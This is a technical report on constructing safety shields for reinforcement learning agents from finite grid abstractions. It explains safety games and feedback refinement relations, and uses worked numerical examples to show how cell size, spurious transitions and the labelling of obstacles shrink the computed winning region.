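# Grid resolution and spurious transitions when building safety shields from finite abstractions

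## Background: shields, cells and the safety game

A shield limits a controller's actions so that the system it controls never enters an unsafe state. Formally, it is a map from states to sets of allowed actions such that any sequence of allowed actions stays safe. Engineers can put a shield around any controller, but most recent work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. The agent picks an action, receives a reward and an observation of the new state, and adjusts its policy (its rule for picking actions) to collect more reward over time. Some trials will be dangerous. Designers can subtract reward for accidents, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even a trained agent may choose an unsafe action.

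*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a player who has to keep a ball bouncing. The player decides ten times a second whether to hit the ball, and a hit has an effect only when the ball is at least four metres up. The researchers gave their agent a penalty of 1 for each hit and 1,000 for letting the ball stop bouncing. It learned to use only about 48 hits in two minutes, but its policy was still not safe. The shield they then computed allows both choices in most of the region where the ball can be kept bouncing, and forces a hit only in a small band of heights and velocities.

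A shield can either give the agent the list of allowed actions before it chooses (a pre-shield) or replace a forbidden choice with an allowed one afterwards (a post-shield). Both use the same map from states to allowed actions, and this report is about how to construct that map.

The term "shield" comes from earlier work by Roderick Bloem and others on enforcing safety properties at run time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to learning agents. The paper's running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between one and two litres a second, the outflow is between zero and one litre a second, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres the tank is still safe, but three seconds of full inflow with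 no outflow would add six litres and fill it. To block such actions in time, a shield needs a model of what the system might do next, and its guarantee holds only if that model includes everything that matters for safety.

### From states to cells

Planning ahead means knowing, for every state, which actions still make it possible to avoid the unsafe states from then on. With finitely many states, a computer can find these actions by working backwards from the unsafe states. But a ball's height and velocity take infinitely many values, so a computer can't go through the states one by one. More fundamentally, the general problem of controlling a nonlinear system to meet a temporal-logic specification is undecidable (*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, 2025), so no algorithm can give the exact answer for every system.

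The usual solution is to replace the system with a finite one that covers everything the real system can do. Calbert (2024), in *Abstraction Relations over Dynamical Systems*, gives three practical reasons: very different systems take one common form, existing algorithms for finite systems can be used, and a controller that acts at discrete moments is easy to run on a computer. The construction takes four steps.

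1. **Time.** Take a system with state x, a vector of n numbers, whose motion follows a differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u), possibly with a bounded disturbance. Here u is the input, the control engineer's word for an action. Fix a sampling period τ. The controller picks an input, holds it for τ, and picks again. Write F(x, u) for the set of states in which the system may be after τ. It is a set because disturbance or chance can lead to more than one outcome.
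2. **Inputs.** Keep a finite number of them. The ball game has two to begin with; for a steering angle the designer has to select some values.
3. **Space.** Cut a bounded part of the state space into boxes, the cells, with width η in each dimension (the widths may differ).
4. **Transitions.** For each cell C and input u, draw a transition to cell C' whenever some state of C can reach C':

C →ᵤ C' if and only if there is an x in C for which F(x, u) meets C'.

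The cells and transitions together form the abstraction, and the cells at the ends of the u-transitions from C are its successor cells under u. Probabilities play no part in it. An outcome that the real system produces once in a million tries gives a transition just as a near-certain one does. (Some shields do work with probabilities and allow actions whose risk stays below a threshold. Those discussed here aim at an absolute guarantee.)

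Authors differ on how to treat the edges of a cell. Brorholt and his co-authors use half-open boxes, so each state lies in exactly one cell. *SCOTS*, Rungger and Zamani's 2016 paper on their tool of that name, uses closed boxes, so a state on a shared face belongs to more than one cell.

The fourth step, deciding whether one cell leads to another, is the hard one. For the bouncing ball, the question can be written as a formula about real numbers, which a computer can decide, though possibly in doubly exponential time. Brorholt and colleagues point out that the question becomes undecidable when the dynamics include trigonometric functions. In practice, tools either compute a set of cells that is certain to contain all the true successors, for instance with a growth bound (a bound on how far two trajectories can drift apart in one period), or estimate the set by simulation. Listing too many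 successors does not endanger safety, but the shield then allows fewer actions.

### The safety game

The abstraction is nondeterministic because one cell and one input usually have several successor cells, and the finite model does not determine which comes next. *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roy, Tabuada and Majumdar, 2010) treats this uncertainty as an adversary. In each round of the safety game, the controller picks an input, and the adversary then picks any of the successors for that cell and input. The controller wins if the play never leaves Safe, the set of cells that lie wholly inside the safe part of the state space. The winning region W is the set of cells from which the controller can win whatever the adversary does.

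A cell belongs to W if it is safe now and the controller has an input that keeps the play in W however the adversary answers:

W = Safe ∩ {C : some input sends all successors of C into W}.

W appears on both sides, so this is an equation to solve, and it can have more than one solution. The empty set always solves it, provided that an input with no listed successor counts as unavailable. The winning region is the largest solution, which mathematicians call the greatest fixed point. To find it, start with W₀ = Safe and repeat

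Wₖ₊₁ = Safe ∩ {C : some input sends all successors of C into Wₖ}.

W₁ contains the cells from which the controller can stay safe for one more step, W₂ those from which it can stay safe for two, and so on. The sets can only shrink, so the process stops after at most as many rounds as there are cells, and the final set is W. A careful implementation takes time proportional to the number of cells and transitions.

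Könighofer and colleagues run the same computation starting from the unsafe cells. In their example, a drone flies over a grid of city blocks in a southwest wind. A drone that heads north may drift northeast, and so may one that heads east. In a cell just west of a building, both courses can therefore end in a collision. The algorithm marks that cell as dangerous and from then on treats it like a building, then looks for cells from which the wind can push the drone into it. When the algorithm finds no more such cells, the unmarked cells are the winning region.

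The shield can now be read off. For each cell C in W, allow

ν(C) = {u : all successors of C under u lie in W}.

This is the most permissive shield on the abstraction, because every other winning strategy chooses its inputs from these sets. Memory would not help, since the inputs the controller should avoid depend only on the current cell. Roy and his co-authors call this shield a maximal strategy, and they were computing it for robots some years before anyone used it to shield a learning agent.

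Alshiekh and his co-authors prove a related property, which they call minimal interference. If their shield blocks an action, then in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action brings a non-zero probability of a violation no matter what the agent does later. The real system is only one of the environments consistent with the abstraction, and the dangerous one may be another. The shield interferes as little as possible given the finite model, but how much it interferes with the real system depends on how closely the model fits, which for a grid depends largely on cell size.

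### A guarantee in one direction

The construction is useful because a shield on cells is also a shield on states. If ν is a shield for the abstraction and [x] is the cell that contains x, then the map σ(x) = ν([x]) is a shield for the real system. The theorem appears in this form in both the 2023 paper on the bouncing ball and *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025).

To prove this, suppose that the state x lies in a cell C of the winning region W and the agent takes an allowed input u. The system moves to a state x' in F(x, u), which lies in some cell C'. Because u can take a state of C to C', the abstraction includes C' as a successor of C under u. The shield allows u only if all these successors are in W, so C' is in W. Every cell of W is safe and has at least one allowed input, so the agent can continue, and the same argument applies at every later step.

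The proof still holds if the list of successors includes superfluous transitions, but not if even one real transition is missing. It also covers only the states at the sampling instants, so the designer has to separately rule out trajectories that enter and leave an unsafe region within one period.

The converse does not hold, since a state whose cell lies outside W may still be safe. The reasons all come from grouping states together. The shield applies one decision to the whole cell, so a cell is excluded from W if states in its left half can stay safe only by braking and those in its right half only by accelerating, even though a controller that knew the exact state could keep both safe. The adversary also has more freedom than the real system. It may pick a successor that only one corner of the cell can reach, then continue from any state in that successor. Each move is possible from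 some state, but there may be no trajectory that makes both. Finally, the computed list of successors is usually longer than the true one, and Calbert illustrates a transition that no state in the cell can make. Transitions that some or all of the states in a cell cannot make are called spurious, and they are the main reason coarse grids give poor shields.

The bouncing ball is an example of this problem. Using a method that over-approximates the successors, Brorholt and colleagues found no safe strategy with cells of width 0.02, but found one that was guaranteed safe with cells of width 0.01. The ball could be kept in play in both cases, so the first failure was due to the coarser grid.

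An empty winning region can therefore mean either that the system has no safe controller or that the abstraction is too coarse to reveal one, and solving the game does not show which. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* accepts this ambiguity in exchange for a guarantee for nonlinear systems, and adds that a controller found this way may cover fewer states than the best one would. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) partly resolves the ambiguity for monotone systems, in which a larger state, input or disturbance always leads to a larger next state. For these systems, and for safety requirements of a matching shape, it pairs the usual abstraction with a second, optimistic one. If even the optimistic abstraction has no controller, neither does the real system. Most systems that people want to shield are not monotone, so the ambiguity remains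 for them.

### Feedback refinement relations

The soundness proof assumes that the running system needs only to look up its current cell and apply one of the inputs listed there. The older theory of abstractions used alternating simulation relations, which give a weaker guarantee. Each input chosen on the abstraction has some counterpart on the real system that produces a matching move, but that counterpart may be a different input and may depend on the exact state.

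Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, use two small examples to show what can go wrong when a controller designed on an abstraction is refined to control the real system. In the first, states 2 and 3 of the real system share one abstract state. Input 1 takes the system from state 2 to state 1, while input 0 can leave it in state 2; in state 3 the two inputs swap roles. The relation between the system and its abstraction holds because each state has an input that works, but a controller that receives only the abstract state cannot determine which input to use. In the second example, the abstract controller needs no memory, but any correct controller for the real system does. In general, the refined controller contains the whole abstraction, which may have millions of states and billions of transitions.

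Their remedy is a stricter relation. A feedback refinement relation links states of the real system to states of the abstraction; on a grid, a state x is linked to the cell C that contains it. In plain words, whatever the controller may do in the cell it may also do in the state, with the same input, and the abstraction foresees every cell in which the system could end up. The two conditions, for each linked pair x and C, are these:

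1. Every input available at C is also available at x.
2. For each such input u, every cell linked to any state in F(x, u) is among the listed successors of C under u.

The second condition has "every cell" where an alternating simulation has only "some cell". This matters in practice with closed boxes, because a state that lands exactly on a shared face belongs to all the adjoining cells, and the abstraction has to list each of them. The grid construction above meets both conditions as long as every input the abstraction allows in a cell is available throughout that cell.

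With a feedback refinement relation, the controller needs neither exact knowledge of the state nor a copy of the abstraction. It needs only a sensor reading precise enough to identify the cell, so a shield can run as a table that lists the allowed inputs for each cell. Reissig and colleagues prove that the relation is sufficient for this arrangement under any specification. They also prove that it is necessary if every controller designed for the abstraction is to work on the real system using only the quantised state. Rungger and Zamani extend the scheme to imperfect sensors. Given a bound on the measurement error, they enlarge the successor sets so that the guarantee still holds when a reading falls in the neighbouring cell.

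### The tools

Software for this kind of construction is older than the idea of shielding a learning agent. *PESSOA* (Mazo, Davitian and Tabuada, 2010) is a tool that turns the design of embedded control software into a problem about finite-state models. It builds two kinds of approximate abstraction. The first is approximately bisimilar to the real system, meaning that each can match the other's moves while their states stay within a distance ε. The second is based on approximate alternating simulation, which requires a match in one direction only and does not need the system to be stable. In both cases the controller meets its specification only up to an error of ε, so a designer who wants strict safety must first widen the unsafe set by that margin. A smaller ε requires a larger abstraction.

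The research report *CoSyMA* (Mouelhi, Girard and Gössler, 2012) describes a tool of the same name that handles a narrower class of systems. These are switched systems, which jump between a few fixed modes of motion, that are also incrementally stable, meaning that trajectories under the same switching signal converge whatever their starting points. Because this stability makes rounding errors fade instead of growing, the tool can round the end of each simulated step to the nearest grid point. Every grid point then has a single successor for each mode and duration, which leaves the adversary no choice of successor. The tool also works with several nested grids and uses the finer ones only where the coarse one fails.

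SCOTS followed in 2016 and needs no stability assumption. It uses growth bounds to compute successor cells, and its abstractions stand in a feedback refinement relation to the sampled system. When the task is to remain in a safe set, SCOTS returns, for each winning cell, all inputs that keep the system in the winning region. These inputs define the most permissive shield, although the paper does not use the term "shield".

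UPPAAL COSHY, from 2025, is explicitly a shield tool and connects directly to a reinforcement-learning tool in the same family. It accepts a much wider range of models than the other three, including systems that mix continuous motion, sudden jumps and random events. However, it estimates transitions by simulation, so its abstraction can lack transitions that the real system can make. The soundness theorem therefore does not apply to its shields, and the evidence for their safety is statistical.

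*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) introduced TempestPy, a Python library that computes pre-shields and post-shields from a finite model supplied by the user and attaches them to standard learning environments. If the observations are continuous, the user also has to choose the cells and write the function that assigns each observation to an abstract state.

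## How spurious transitions shrink the winning region: an example solved by hand

A system with one state variable is enough to show how much a grid can lose, and it is small enough to check with pencil and paper. Take

x⁺ = 1.5x + u, with u ∈ {−0.5, 0, 0.5},

where x⁺ is the state one sampling period after x. The safe set is [−2, 2]. With u = 0, every step multiplies the distance from zero by 1.5, and the other two inputs can push the state back by only half a unit.

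### The true winning region

The controller can stay safe forever from exactly the states in [−1, 1]. If x is between −2/3 and 2/3, the input 0 keeps the next state between −1 and 1. If x is between 2/3 and 1, the input −0.5 gives a next state between 0.5 and 1. If x is between −1 and −2/3, the input 0.5 gives a next state between −1 and −0.5.

If the state starts slightly outside, at x = 1 + d, the best input is −0.5, and the next state is 1.5(1 + d) − 0.5 = 1 + 1.5d. The excess over 1 grows by half at every step, however small it is at first. From x = 1.01 the state stays within [−2, 2] for eleven steps and leaves on the twelfth.

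Control theorists call such a region the maximal controlled invariant set. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) warns that in discrete time, checking the direction of motion on the boundary of a candidate set isn't enough. A state can jump from inside the set to outside without landing on the boundary, so the argument above covers the whole interval.

### The same game on cells

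We divide the line into cells of width η centred at multiples of η, and name each cell by its centre c. Only cells wholly inside [−2, 2] count as safe. Under input u, the exact image of cell c is an interval with centre 1.5c + u and radius 1.5·η/2. For comparison, we also use a cruder bound with the same centre but radius 2.5·η/2. This larger interval contains the exact one, so the shield built from it is still sound.

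With η = 1 and exact images, the safe cells are −1, 0 and 1, which cover [−1.5, 1.5]. Input −0.5 sends cell 1 to [0.25, 1.75], which overlaps the unsafe cell 2, and the other inputs send it further right. The first round therefore removes cell 1 and, by symmetry, cell −1. Cell 0 survives because input 0 sends it to [−0.75, 0.75]. In the second round, only cell 0 is left, and it survives only if its image fits inside the cell. The image is 1.5 times as wide as the cell, so it doesn't fit under any input, and the winning region is empty.

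With η = 0.5 there are seven safe cells, centered at −1.5 through 1.5. The first round removes the outermost pair, since even the best input sends cell 1.5 to [1.375, 2.125], which extends beyond the safe cells. The second round removes cells 1 and −1, because input −0.5 sends cell 1 to [0.625, 1.375] and the remaining cells end at 1.25. That leaves three cells covering [−0.75, 0.75]. Input −0.5 sends cell 0.5 to [−0.125, 0.625], and input 0 sends cell 0 to [−0.375, 0.375]. Both images stay within the remaining cells, as does the image of cell −0.5 by symmetry, so no more cells are removed.

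The table gives all eight runs. Because of the symmetry, it lists only the rightmost surviving cell, first among the safe cells and then after each round that removes cells. No image ends exactly on a cell's edge in these runs, so closed and half-open boxes give the same results.

| Cell size η | Bound | Outermost cell, round by round | Winning region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exact | 1, 0, none | empty |
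| 1 | loose | 1, 0, none | empty |
| 0.5 | exact | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | [−0.75, 0.75] |
| 0.5 | loose | 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0, none | empty |
| 0.25 | exact | 1.75, 1.25, 1, 0.75 | [−0.875, 0.875] |
| 0.25 | loose | 1.75, 1.25, 1, 0.75, 0.5 | [−0.625, 0.625] |
| 0.1 | exact | 1.9, 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 1, 0.9 | [−0.95, 0.95] |
| 0.1 | loose | 1.9, 1.5, 1.2, 1, 0.9, 0.8 | [−0.85, 0.85] |

The loose bound at η = 0.25 gives a smaller winning region than the exact bound at η = 0.5, although it uses fifteen safe cells instead of seven. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (2018) describes the usual dilemma, in which a large η may leave no controller to find and a small η may make the computation intractable. In this example, a designer who halves the cell size without tightening the bound does more computation and still gets a smaller region than the exact bound gives on the coarser grid.

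A little algebra explains the pattern. Let e be the right-hand edge of the outermost winning cell and r the radius of its image. The cell's centre is e − η/2, and its image under −0.5 must not reach beyond e:

1.5(e − η/2) − 0.5 + r ≤ e, which simplifies to e ≤ 1 + 1.5η − 2r.

With the exact radius this gives e ≤ 1, so the winning region loses only the cells that straddle the true boundary. No shield that treats all states in a cell alike could keep those cells. (At η = 1 this condition would allow cell 0, but that cell can't contain its own image.) With the loose radius the condition becomes e ≤ 1 − η, so the region loses a strip of width η at each end, and more where the cell edges don't line up with the strip.

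Besides shrinking the winning region, a coarse grid can rule out safe inputs inside it. At x = 0 all three inputs are truly safe, since they lead to −0.5, 0 and 0.5. At η = 0.5 with exact images, however, cell 0 allows only the input 0, because the input 0.5 sends the cell to [0.125, 0.875], which overlaps the losing cell 1. Cells 0.5 and −0.5 also have one allowed input each, so the shield acts as a complete controller and leaves a learning agent no choice of input. At η = 0.25, cell 0 allows all three inputs again.

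### A path that no trajectory follows

At η = 1 the winning region is empty, even though a state at x = 0 can stay there forever with u = 0. The adversary in the game defeats that strategy by moving from cell 0 to cell 1 under input 0, then from cell 1 to the unsafe cell 2 under input −0.5. Each transition is real, the first from any state in cell 0 above 1/3 and the second from any state in cell 1 above 4/3. But the trajectory from x = 0 makes neither, and no other state in cell 0 can make both.

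*A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia et al., 2026) gives a test for such paths. The test starts with all the states of the first cell, computes their image, keeps only the part inside the next cell on the path, and repeats. If nothing is left at some step, the path is spurious. Here cell 0 is [−0.5, 0.5] and its image is [−0.75, 0.75]. The part inside cell 1 is [0.5, 0.75]. Input −0.5 sends this part to [0.25, 0.625], which is well short of cell 2, so the path is spurious.

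Three cells are enough to control this system, although the grid is too coarse to prove that the control works. A controller that knows only the current cell can keep every state in [−1, 1] safe forever by applying 0 in cell 0, −0.5 in cell 1 and 0.5 in cell −1. States in cell 0 then move to at most 0.75 in either direction, and states between 0.5 and 1 move to somewhere between 0.25 and 1.

The abstraction doesn't record how the play reached cell 1, so the adversary can continue from 1.4, even though no point in cell 0 can reach 1.4 under input 0. In *Comparing Asynchronous l-Complete Approximations and Quotient Based Abstractions*, Schmuck, Tabuada and Raisch (2015) compare building such paths to a game of dominoes. Each domino shows a short stretch of real behaviour, and a player may add another if its beginning matches the end of the last. Longer dominoes must match over a longer stretch,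 so they permit fewer false paths.

In the η = 1 example, dominoes of three cells are too short to rule out reaching the unsafe cell, because 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 2 are both real sequences that chain into a path to it. Dominoes of four cells rule this path out. A state that enters cell 1 from cell 0 is at most 0.75, then at most 0.625, then at most 0.4375, so it must be back in cell 0 after two visits to cell 1.

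### Two sources of spurious transitions

The example contains two sorts of spurious transition, and they need different remedies.

Some transitions are real for only part of a cell. At η = 1, the move from cell 1 to cell 2 under −0.5 is real for x above 4/3 and impossible for the rest of the cell, including all the states from 0.5 to 1 that the controller could have kept safe. A tighter bound cannot remove this transition, because the abstraction would be unsound without it. If the shield applies the same inputs throughout a cell and looks only at the current cell, the only remedy is smaller cells.

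Other transitions cannot occur from any state in the cell. With η = 0.5, the loose bound gives cell 0.5 the image [−0.375, 0.875] under input −0.5, so the abstraction lists cell 1 as a successor. Only states at 5/6 or above can reach cell 1 under this input, but cell 0.5 ends at 0.75. A tighter bound removes this transition without changing the grid. Peper and colleagues reserve "spurious" for transitions like this one, while other authors use it for both kinds.

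Some ways around the first problem keep the original grid but change what the controller has to do. One is to add memory to the model. *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems* (Banse, Romao and colleagues, 2022) shows a system with two cells, a and b, in which every state that crosses from a to b returns to a on the next step. Other states in b stay in b, so a model without memory also allows the path a, b, b, which a model that tracks the previous cell rules out. The paper's convergence proof treats each history as a set of states, so memory also splits the cells, according to where the state came from.

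Another way is to let the input vary within the cell. *Dionysos.jl* (2024), a paper on a software platform for building abstractions, notes that using one constant input per cell adds a lot of nondeterminism when trajectories move apart, as they do here by a factor of 1.5. If the actuator could produce every value between −0.5 and 0.5, the rule u = −x would send cell 0 at η = 1 to [−0.25, 0.25], so the cell's only successor would be itself. *Memoryless concretization relation* (2024) also suggests varying the input within a cell, and notes that the amount of nondeterminism directly affects whether the abstract problem has a solution.

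Loose bounds are common in practice because a single formula for the whole state space is convenient. In *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* (2010), for example, the abstraction has a transition to a grid point whenever a ball around that point intersects a ball around the end of one computed trajectory. The second ball's radius is a bound on how far trajectories can drift apart plus an allowance for rounding the input. This radius is the same across the state space, so it has to be large enough for the worst-case state.

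Spurious transitions can prevent a controller from being found, as Li, Liu and Ozay (2015) showed in *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation*. Their first example was a pendulum that had to stay within a range of angles and speeds and eventually settle in a smaller one. At one state and input, their local method, which linearises the motion around each cell and tracks the error, gave 4 successor cells. A global bound of the Lyapunov type (one that uses a single energy-like function) gave 49 on the same grid. The local abstraction led to a controller and the global one did not. In a second test, on cruise control with small delays and measurement errors, the two abstractions had 20 and 30 transitions around one speed, and again only the one with fewer led to a controller. The shape of the bound can matter as well. *Computing abstractions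 of nonlinear systems* (2009) reports a control problem that became unsolvable when ellipsoids replaced tighter enclosures of the cells.

Peper and colleagues also compared two ways of bounding each cell's image on the same grid, using a car that has to reach the top of a steep slope under a fixed policy. With bounding boxes, a cell had 4.64 successors on average and 80 at most. With polytopes, which follow the shape of the image more closely, the average fell to 4.37 and the maximum to 51. The share of truly successful cells that the model checker could verify rose from 83.6% to 89.1%. The averages barely differ, so most of the gain probably came from a few badly distorted cells.

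Their results for a steered vehicle show how much of the winning region can be lost even when every transition is real. They built this abstraction only from observed moves, so it may have missed some. It still verified only 24% of the cells from which the vehicle actually reaches its goal. Much of the loss came from self-loops, transitions from a cell to itself, which let the model stay in one cell forever when the vehicle would soon drive out. After the researchers deleted the self-loops they could certify as temporary, the figure rose to 63%. Self-loops don't cause this loss in a safety game, where staying in a safe cell is a win, but they come from the same lack of memory as the path 0 → 1 → 2.

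### How one bad transition spreads

A spurious transition can remove cells from the winning region far from the cell where it starts. For example, suppose we add one spurious transition, from cell 0.5 to cell 1 under input −0.5, to the exact abstraction at η = 0.5, whose winning cells are −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

1. Cell 1 is a losing cell, so cell 0.5 can no longer use −0.5. That was its only allowed input, and the cell drops out.
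2. Cell 0 depended on input 0, which can lead to cell 0.5. Its other inputs can lead to cell 1 or cell −1, so it drops out too.
3. Cell −0.5 depended on input 0.5, which can lead to cell 0. It has no alternative either, and the winning region is empty.

One false transition has removed all three cells, including one on the opposite side of the origin. The number of cells lost depends on how much margin the other cells have. At η = 0.25 and η = 0.1, the loose bound adds many false transitions but removes only one cell at each end, because the cells further in have inputs that keep even the false successors inside the winning region.

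The same thing happens in larger examples. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) computed shields for a pole balanced on a moving cart, using the pole's angle and angular velocity as the two state variables. A grid of 30 × 30 cells gave a usable shield, but on a 20 × 20 grid every cell was marked unsafe. When they stopped the coarse computation after three rounds, the boundaries roughly matched those of the finished shield on the finer grid. The stopped computation guarantees safety for only three steps, but it suggests that the coarse transitions were reasonable one at a time and that the error built up over the rounds.

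### An oscillator around a disc

The same paper has a two-dimensional example in which the winning region computed on the grid is empty. The system is a harmonic oscillator whose state (x, y) circles the origin clockwise at constant speed. It has only one input, which has no effect. A disc-shaped obstacle is centred at the origin. Every orbit that starts outside the disc stays at the same distance from the origin, so it is safe. The grid divides the square from −2 to 2 in each direction into sixteen cells of width 1. The sampling period is 1.2, during which the state turns by 1.2 radians, or about 69 degrees.

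Brorholt and colleagues report that the fixed point marks every cell unsafe, which is easy to check by hand. The disc overlaps the four cells that meet at the origin, so these are unsafe from the start. The cell with x from 1 to 2 and y from 0 to 1 contains the state (1.02, 0.05), which moves to about (0.42, −0.93), inside one of those four. The cell below it contains (1.02, −0.05), which also moves into one of the four. By symmetry, all eight cells along the sides of the square are marked unsafe, leaving only the four corners. The corner state (1.1, 1.1) moves to about (1.42, −0.63), which is in one of these side cells, so the corners are marked unsafe too.

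All these transitions are real for some state of the cell, so a tighter bound would change nothing. Finer partitions would not yield a safe strategy for this period either, although Brorholt and colleagues remark that they could, since safety matters only at the sampling instants. Because 1.2 radians is not a rational fraction of a full turn, an orbit eventually enters every cell whose interior its circle crosses. For one cell on a circle of radius less than 2 to be winning, all the others on that circle must be winning too. But squares can't form a ring with a smooth inner edge, so some of those cells reach closer to the origin than others. Orbits through those closer states cross cells that reach closer still, and so on until a cell reaches the disc. Therefore, however small the squares are, no cell that an orbit of radius less than 2 passes through is winning.

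The oscillator is an extreme case because the controller cannot correct the drift that the grid introduces. The paper's satellite model adds inputs that move the state inwards or outwards by 1% per period, several smaller obstacles, and a shorter period of 0.05. With 176,400 cells a shield exists, but it still marks a large area around the central obstacle as unsafe, even though moving straight ahead or outwards from there is safe. A grid in polar coordinates, whose cell edges follow the orbits, removes the problem in both models.

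## Setting the domain and labelling cells at its edges and around obstacles

A grid can cover only a bounded part of the state space, so the designer first chooses a box, called the domain, and then labels the cells that are unsafe from the start. Both choices can rule out safe states before any transitions are computed.

### Cells that straddle an obstacle

A cell that overlaps an unsafe set at all must count as unsafe. Suppose a cell is nine-tenths free floor and one-tenth wall. If the designer labelled it safe, the shield could allow an input that takes the system into the wall.

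Brorholt and colleagues round a set X to cells in two ways. The inner approximation contains the cells that lie entirely inside X, and the outer approximation contains the cells that intersect X. The designer takes the inner approximation of the safe set or, equivalently, removes the outer approximation of the unsafe set.

SCOTS has an option for each, INNER and OUTER. It represents a cell by its centre p and accepts a bound z on the sensor error in each coordinate, which is zero by default. Let B(p) be the box around p with half-width η/2 + z, so that it contains every true state that could give a reading in the cell. For a polytope R (a set with flat sides), Rungger and Zamani define

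INNER = {p : B(p) ⊆ R} and OUTER = {p : B(p) ∩ R ≠ ∅}.

For an ellipsoid {x : |L(x − y)| ≤ 1} with centre y, the tool uses a quicker test. It computes r, the largest value of |Lx| over the box B(0). INNER then selects the cells whose centres p satisfy |L(p − y)| ≤ 1 − r, and OUTER those with |L(p − y)| ≤ 1 + r. The test is sound, but OUTER can block cells that don't touch the obstacle. For example, a cell to the right of a disc and level with its centre touches the disc only if p is within 0.5η of the edge, but OUTER blocks the cell if p is within 0.71η. The user has to choose between INNER and OUTER, and removing an obstacle with INNER by mistake would leave all the cells that straddle its edge unblocked.

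Adding the sensor error to the system's transitions instead can produce a controller that fails on the real system, as a four-state example from Reissig and colleagues shows. The sensor can confuse states b and c, and the controller applies input 1 when the sensor reads b and input 0 when it reads c. If the error is part of the transitions, a reading of b means that the system is in b, so the controller works in the model. In reality, the system can stay in c while the sensor reports b every time, so the controller applies the wrong input forever.

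A finer grid reduces the cell size η but not the measurement error z. In the aircraft-landing example from the user manual *SCOTS (0.2)* (Rungger, 2017), the cells are about 17 cm high and the altitude reading can be off by 5 cm either way, so the box B(p) is already 60% taller than the cell.

### Where the grid lines fall

The blocked area depends on both η and the position of the grid. For example, a square obstacle that covers 0.1 to 1.1 in both directions has a true area of 1. The table gives the area of the blocked cells for three kinds of grid.

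| Cell size η | Closed cells, edges at multiples of η | Half-open cells, edges at multiples of η | Closed cells, centres at multiples of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 2.56 |
| 0.2 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.44 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 0.05 | 1.21 | 1.1025 | 1.1025 |

In the first column, reducing the cell width from 0.4 to 0.1 multiplies the number of cells by sixteen but leaves the blocked area unchanged. At 0.4 and 0.2, the blocked cells run from 0 to 1.2 in each direction. At 0.1, the grid lines coincide with the sides of the obstacle, but closed cells include their faces, so the ring of cells that only touch the obstacle is also unsafe, and the same region is blocked. The area falls to 1.21 only at 0.05, where this ring is half as wide.

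Half-open cells, which include their lower edges but not their upper ones, remove half of the ring at η = 0.1, because the cell from 0 to 0.1 no longer contains the point 0.1 but the cell from 1.1 to 1.2 still contains 1.1. If the obstacle also excludes its upper edges, the blocked area is exactly 1.

SCOTS uses the grid in the last column, which is the first grid shifted by half a cell. At η = 0.4, the shift adds a fourth row and column of blocked cells. At η = 0.2, it puts the grid lines exactly on the obstacle's sides, the worst place for closed cells. Rungger warns that the tool does not guard against rounding errors, so when a cell's edge and an obstacle's side coincide, rounding may determine whether the cell counts as touching. A designer can avoid this by enlarging the obstacle slightly before labelling.

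If cell centres lie at multiples of η, halving η can increase the blocked area. A square obstacle spanning −0.15 to 0.15 on each axis fits in a single cell at η = 0.4, which blocks an area of 0.16. At η = 0.2, it overlaps nine cells with a total area of 0.36. The area can grow because some new cells straddle the edges of old ones. Dividing η by three avoids this problem because every old edge is also an edge in the new grid.

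UPPAAL COSHY lets the user shift the grid by setting the offset ω at which its half-open cells start. Cells may have a different width in each dimension, but UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* specifies that all cells are the same size. If the offset aligns a cell boundary with one side of an obstacle, the opposite side also falls on a boundary only if the obstacle is a whole number of cells wide.

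### How the loss scales with cell size

Averaged over all positions of the grid, a box-shaped obstacle with sides ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ blocks a volume of

(ℓ₁ + η)(ℓ₂ + η)…(ℓₙ + η).

For the unit square this gives 1.96, 1.44, 1.21 and 1.1025 at the four cell sizes, so at η = 0.4 the table's 1.44 is below average and its 2.56 is above average. For small η, the excess is about half the obstacle's surface area times η. The excess is larger for slanted boundaries, up to √n/2 times the surface area times η, or about 0.71 times the perimeter times η in the plane. Halving the cell size therefore roughly halves the average volume lost to labelling. Sensor error adds 2z to each bracket.

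The relative loss grows with the number of dimensions in which the obstacle is bounded. When the cells are a tenth as wide as the obstacle, the blocked volume is on average 21% larger than the obstacle in two dimensions, 46% larger in four and 77% larger in six. But a wall usually blocks a position at every speed and heading, so only the position variables count toward the number of dimensions.

Since this loss occurs only at boundaries, small cells help little elsewhere. In the obstacle-avoidance example of *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications*, the coarsest cells cover almost the whole region where the controller works, and finer ones appear only around the obstacles and at the edge of the safe set.

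### Testing a cell at sample points

The formulas for INNER and OUTER need a safe set with a simple shape. UPPAAL COSHY accepts any condition that its modelling language can express, so it tests points in each cell instead. It places n evenly spaced points along each dimension, giving nᵏ points in a k-dimensional cell, and labels the cell safe if all of them satisfy the condition.

The test is exact when the unsafe states form a separate mode of the model, such as the bouncing ball's Stop mode. Each cell belongs to only one mode, so checking a single point shows whether the whole cell is unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues describe this as the common case.

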